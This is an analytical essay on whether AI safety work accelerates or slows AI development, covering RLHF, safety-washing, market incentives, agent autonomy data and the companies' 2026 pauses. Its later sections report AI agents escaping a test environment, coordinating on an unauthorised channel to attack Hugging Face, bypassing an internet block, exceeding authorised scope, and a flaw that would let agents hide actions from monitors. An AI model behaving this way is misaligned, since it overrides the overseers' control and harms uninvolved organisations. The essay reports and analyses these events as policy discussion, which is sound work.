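Some AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that their work could also lead companies to release a dangerous system they would otherwise have held back. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby won't sell. If researchers fix that fault, its maker can earn enough to build a far more capable robot, which may have a different fault that nobody has noticed.

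Whether the research does harm then depends partly on how systems fail. Suppose a system needs 100 units of safety research to be completely safe, but its maker will release it after 40. If failures are gradual, each missing unit causes 1 unit of harm. If safety is all-or-nothing, any shortfall causes 100 units of harm.

| Safety research | Released? | Harm if failures are gradual | Harm if safety is all-or-nothing |
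|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Yes | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | Yes | 30 | 100 |
| 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Going from 30 to 50 units of research does harm in both cases because it gets the system released. After that, more research either helps or makes no difference. The argument is therefore strongest if alignment is very hard, a near miss is as bad as no attempt, and fear is still keeping companies from releasing their systems. It also matters whether outside research replaces work that companies would do anyway. Companies will pay to stop their own chatbots from insulting customers, but a theory about future systems, which every company could use, is less likely to be developed without outside help.

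Guest and colleagues describe a dangerous valley, which follows the same pattern as the gradual column: a system is safe enough for its maker to profit but not safe enough for everyone else. They point out that the valley can begin before release, because a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous while it is still in training. A safety method could therefore lead a company to start a training run it would otherwise have avoided. A partial improvement can also create this danger by persuading regulators and the public to drop their objections.

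People may also think a system is safer than it is. A company might do safety research mainly to look responsible, which Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing". Sincere research can also mislead people if it hides warning signs. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not train its Sydney chatbot more carefully, because Sydney's outbursts did little damage and made many more people aware of the alignment problem.

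Another argument, made in 2026, is that safety research can put a reckless laboratory ahead of a cautious one, because nobody has to adopt its findings. Suppose two laboratories are equally advanced, and researchers show that every new model needs an extra safety test. The cautious laboratory adds the test and loses two months a year, while the reckless one ignores it. After three years the cautious laboratory is six months behind, and the gap may then widen, because better models attract more investment and help more with research. On this view, safety research needs laws requiring every laboratory to apply its findings.

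That argument works for tests and delays, but much less well for methods that improve the product. RLHF helped the company that adopted it, and rivals soon copied the method. Researchers can't always choose which kind of result they get, but they can often tell in advance whether a method is likely to please customers or to delay a release.

### The case for doing the work anyway

Christiano defended RLHF mainly by arguing that people have to solve basic problems before they can study harder ones. He expected RLHF to fail for very capable systems, partly because people can't judge work they don't understand. But researchers could only guess at such failures until somebody had built a system that learned from human judgements. More ambitious alignment methods also use many of the same techniques.

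He doubted that leaving simple faults unfixed would force companies to find deeper solutions. In his view, a company with a badly behaved chatbot would just apply RLHF later, or a cruder fix. If he is right, Sydney gave the public a useful warning but would not have led Microsoft to solve the underlying problem.

Christiano also worried about an "overhang", meaning abilities that AI systems already have but few people have noticed. If companies avoided RLHF, progress might be slower at first and then much more sudden once people realised what the systems could do. He thought most useful safety work would happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind, so he preferred gradual progress to a late rush. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that finding hidden abilities itself speeds AI up. Developers build each discovery into the next model, and nobody knows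 beforehand which abilities are safe. Closing an overhang early helps most if it would certainly have closed anyway and the discovery doesn't attract more money in the meantime, but ChatGPT did attract more money.

Another commenter argued that if RLHF would have come anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a lot. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well. His defence works best if safety researchers gained more from having RLHF early than companies did.

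Some alignment work avoids much of this dispute because it informs people without improving the product. Guest and colleagues, for example, recommend building small, deliberately misaligned systems in the laboratory to see how they go wrong. A convincing demonstration could help companies and governments agree about the danger. Reassuring results could still lead to a release, but the decision would at least rest on better evidence.

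### Would solving alignment win the race?

Others have urged companies to work on alignment because it would speed them up. In 2023 some argued that whoever solved it would win the race to build AI that surpasses people, because they thought no government or company board would allow the release of a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. RLHF depends on people spotting bad answers, and nobody could reliably check 100,000 lines of code written by a machine smarter than they are. A company might then be able to build such a system but not use it until it could show that the system was safe.

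If this is right, solving alignment would speed up AI more than any other discovery, because it would remove the last obstacle. Leading companies paused some of their work in 2026 after losing control of AI agents, so a lack of control can slow AI down.

The claim also assumes that society can stop an unsafe release, which is easier if a company wants to sell a system to the public than if it quietly uses the system for its own research. It assumes that experts would recognise a solution. If they disagreed, the company with the best method might have to wait while a less careful rival went ahead. A solution also gives its owner a lead only if rivals don't get it, so a company that wanted to win would have a reason to keep its method secret. That would leave everyone else's systems more dangerous.

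### Can companies charge more for safer AI?

Safety might also pay in less dramatic ways. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes makes expensive mistakes, for example by giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The cost of these mistakes falls with the amount of safety training:

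cost of mistakes = b / n^β

Here n is the amount of training data aimed at safety, b is the cost of mistakes when n is 1, and β measures how quickly that cost falls as n grows. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost.

Suppose a booking costs an agency $50 to handle without AI and $48 with it, plus $1 for mistakes. The AI then saves $1 per booking. If the supplier has the bargaining power to get half of that, it earns 50 cents per booking above its running costs. If the supplier quadruples the safety data, mistakes cost only 50 cents, so the saving rises to $1.50 and the supplier's share to 75 cents. The supplier earns more from a safer model even though it never pays for the mistakes.

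But the supplier may still do too little safety training. If extra training costs 30 cents per booking and saves the industry 50 cents, it is worth doing for the industry, but the supplier gains only 25 cents, so it won't do it. The supplier has to pay for the training before it negotiates the fees, so it can't make the agencies cover the cost. The agencies can add their own safety training, and competition pushes them to do more than would maximize the industry's profit, because lower costs let each agency take business from the others.

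A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model. But a very strict minimum cuts profits so much that some agencies may decide not to use AI, or the supplier may leave the market. A subsidy for safety training avoids this, but someone has to pay for it.

Tsoy's model shows how safety could bring money into the AI industry, but it contains no data on real fees and so can't show how much. It also assumes that AI changes a business's costs only slightly, and it leaves out catastrophes. We can therefore learn little from it about whether safer AI would lead to a boom in use, or about the risks that worry Christiano and Habryka most.

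### Do people hand over more as they gain experience?

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, unless the user turns this off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

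This looks like people taking more risk as they come to trust a technology, but there are other explanations. Anthropic points out that some users may have changed the default setting to suit their preferences once they knew the product. People who disliked working with an agent may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, so the experienced group would be more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

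Experienced users still paid attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in more when something seems unusual. They may be willing to skip the approvals because they can stop the agent at any time. If so, the stop button encourages people to let the agent do more on its own.

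The longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's models grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released a new model, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Use could therefore grow if trust improves, though some users may keep tasks short because they have nothing longer to delegate.

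Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from someone who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work. Experts may delegate more because they give clearer instructions, not because they trust the agent more. Claude rated each user's expertise partly by how precise their instructions were, which makes the link between expertise and delegation harder to interpret.

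Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and neither varied how obedient it was. To measure the effect of obedience, Anthropic could randomly give some users a more reliably obedient version and see whether they delegated more and whether the total number of serious mistakes rose or fell.

### Why businesses hold back

In surveys, businesses give a different reason for holding back on AI. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked firms what made it hard for them to adopt AI. The most common answer, from 39% of firms, was trouble finding a use for it; 21% mentioned cost and 16% a lack of skills. In a US Census Bureau survey the following winter, firms with no plans to use AI most often said it didn't apply to their business.

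These answers suggest that fear of losing control was not the main obstacle for most firms. But some firms may have answered "no use for it" because AI was too unreliable. A law firm, for example, may see no use for an assistant until it stops inventing court cases. The surveys also include many small businesses with little to automate, and they predate the widespread use of AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act on their own. A bank deciding whether to let an agent move money, or a hospital deciding whether to let one change patients' records, may worry more about control.

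## Have failures of control slowed AI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI and its rivals then stopped several pieces of work, so if poor control slows a technology down, the effect should be visible in the following months.

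| Company | What went wrong | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same attack, and signs that a new model was very good at hacking | Its largest planned training run | At least ten days, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into three organisations during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
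| OpenAI, September | An agent got round a block on internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what testers had authorised | Its October release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |
| Anthropic, November | Nothing | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

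### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the July attack. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks while engineers improved the isolation of the training environments and extended monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

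The attack was only one of OpenAI's reasons for the delay. On 7 August it had concluded that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches this level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Part of the delay therefore came from a rule OpenAI had written the year before, which could also have applied to a well-behaved model with the same ability.

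OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of good behaviour before starting its largest run. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the largest run started on 28 August. Safety and alignment work moved to the more secure environments first, so the delay also changed which research went ahead.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the two training pauses did, which lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could then do about 17% less of that work (1/1.2 as much). Over a year, the loss would equal stopping the work for two months. The real loss is probably smaller, since the added computing varies between tasks and OpenAI can buy more computers.

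On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused work on its other most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

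The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But in its own report, OpenAI gives the 20 September incident as the reason for the pause.

To find other gaps, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed them, strengthened its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October with no live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could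 easily use without its monitors detecting them.

OpenAI decided for itself when this was good enough. Separately, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

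Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who might have had a new version in October waited a few more weeks.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

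In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next flagship model until January so that it could improve security and alignment first. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved staff from making its models more capable to making them safer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed enough by January.

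### What carried on

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give full access only to a small group of testers. This restriction let OpenAI sell the model's other abilities before everyone could safely use all of them.

The July attack didn't seem to put customers off. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a week after the launch, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A shortage of computing power was then limiting subscriber numbers, at least on that plan.

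One company's pause didn't stop the others. On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second training pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is no slower than the trend since September 2024, which has been about 14 points a year.

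But the index could hardly have shown the effect of the pauses. At 14 points a year, losing two weeks of progress would lower the score by about half a point. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by almost that much on one older model's score. Astra's score also mostly reflects work OpenAI did before the delays began.

US Census data have a similar limitation, because they mostly cover the time before businesses could have reacted to the attack. They show that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August.

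Failures of control could also slow adoption without slowing development. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. If a laboratory kept a model to itself, the public would get it later or never, but its researchers could still use it to build the next one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

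### Control over systems and control over speed

After the failures, some people asked for better control over AI systems, and others asked for control over how fast companies develop them. A company can have either kind of control without the other. For example, it can monitor its systems very well and still develop AI as fast as possible.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It mainly concerns control over systems, and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

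Trump had rejected such a limit a few days earlier. After agreeing with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Condon writes that Trump considers the fears about AI overblown. So although his government was the least willing to slow AI down, it still supported more control over it.

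Many people inside the companies wanted more coordination on the pace of development. That summer more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, signed a letter calling for it, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, the signers argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

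Company policies already reflected this competition. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had likewise said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's later pauses show that it would still stop some work for a few weeks, but not that it would let a rival overtake it.

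In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to help build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but said that limits on speed would need cooperation from others.

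Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk, which would make slowing down a way to gain control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The company therefore continues partly because it is confident that people will be able to control AI.

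That November essay proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The law would also impose a waiting period, of 60 to 90 days according to La Nación, before an AI system could build its own successor without humans involved. Anthropic has begun a smaller version of this, waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it for research into the abilities of the next one.

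On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different limit, in which companies would agree on a maximum level of capability and stay below it until they could monitor their models better. One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that companies use different data for this, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore keep to such a limit while its models became more capable.

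Both proposals tie the speed of development to control, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep pace with safety research. If a company needs 60 days to show that an AI model is safe, a test that gives the same assurance in 10 days would let it move on 50 days sooner. Better control would then speed up development, but only at companies that obey the limit.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are good enough. He objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, a company could pass every check and still be developing AI too fast.

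### Are failures a useful brake?

Guest and colleagues thought the outbursts of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot might have been a useful warning, and the Hugging Face attack is a stronger example. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it led OpenAI to pause training and helped convince Amodei that the industry should slow down. If the test environment had been a little more secure in July, people might have discovered the problem later, with more capable agents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

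One reply is that such slowdowns come only after something has gone wrong, and don't last long. In September OpenAI took 11 days to repair its systems and start again. When a failure exposes a gap in a network, engineers have a reason to close it, but closing it may not address why the agent looked for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

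Failures also harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody sees, and those give nobody a reason to slow down. METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

Companies can get many of the same warnings by testing their systems deliberately. OpenAI told its agents to attack its own systems, and they found many flaws. Anthropic delayed its next model without any incident. Politicians might be more likely than engineers to dismiss a deliberate test as artificial, but the real attack didn't persuade Trump to slow AI down either. There is therefore little reason to leave small faults unfixed, though there is good reason to publish them.

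### What a few months can show

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that failures can stop particular training runs. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, it added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow the release of new models. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from training to use inside the company, and another before release.

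It is much harder to tell how much these delays slowed AI as a whole. A run that starts two weeks late may finish less than two weeks late, because engineers can use the pause to prepare data, fix software or run smaller experiments, as they did at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay could also be longer than the pause, if the people who repaired the security systems would otherwise have been working on the next model.

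Other causes of faster progress could hide a slowdown from failures of control. Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Suppose this investment would have raised progress from 14 to 18 points a year on Epoch's index, but delays from these failures reduced it to 16. The index would still show progress speeding up, even though the failures had slowed it.

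The companies are also describing their own behaviour. A company may call an ordinary delay a safety measure because that sounds better than saying the model was late. It may also keep quiet about a pause that would worry investors. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, so it was at least willing to give new shareholders unwelcome news. But outsiders don't know whether the original November date was realistic.

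Most of the cases come from OpenAI. Some of its rivals may have slowed down to check their own systems, while others may have hurried to take advantage of its pauses. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every company could help to separate these effects. Before anything went wrong, they could record when each company planned to start and finish a training run, then later compare those dates with the actual ones.
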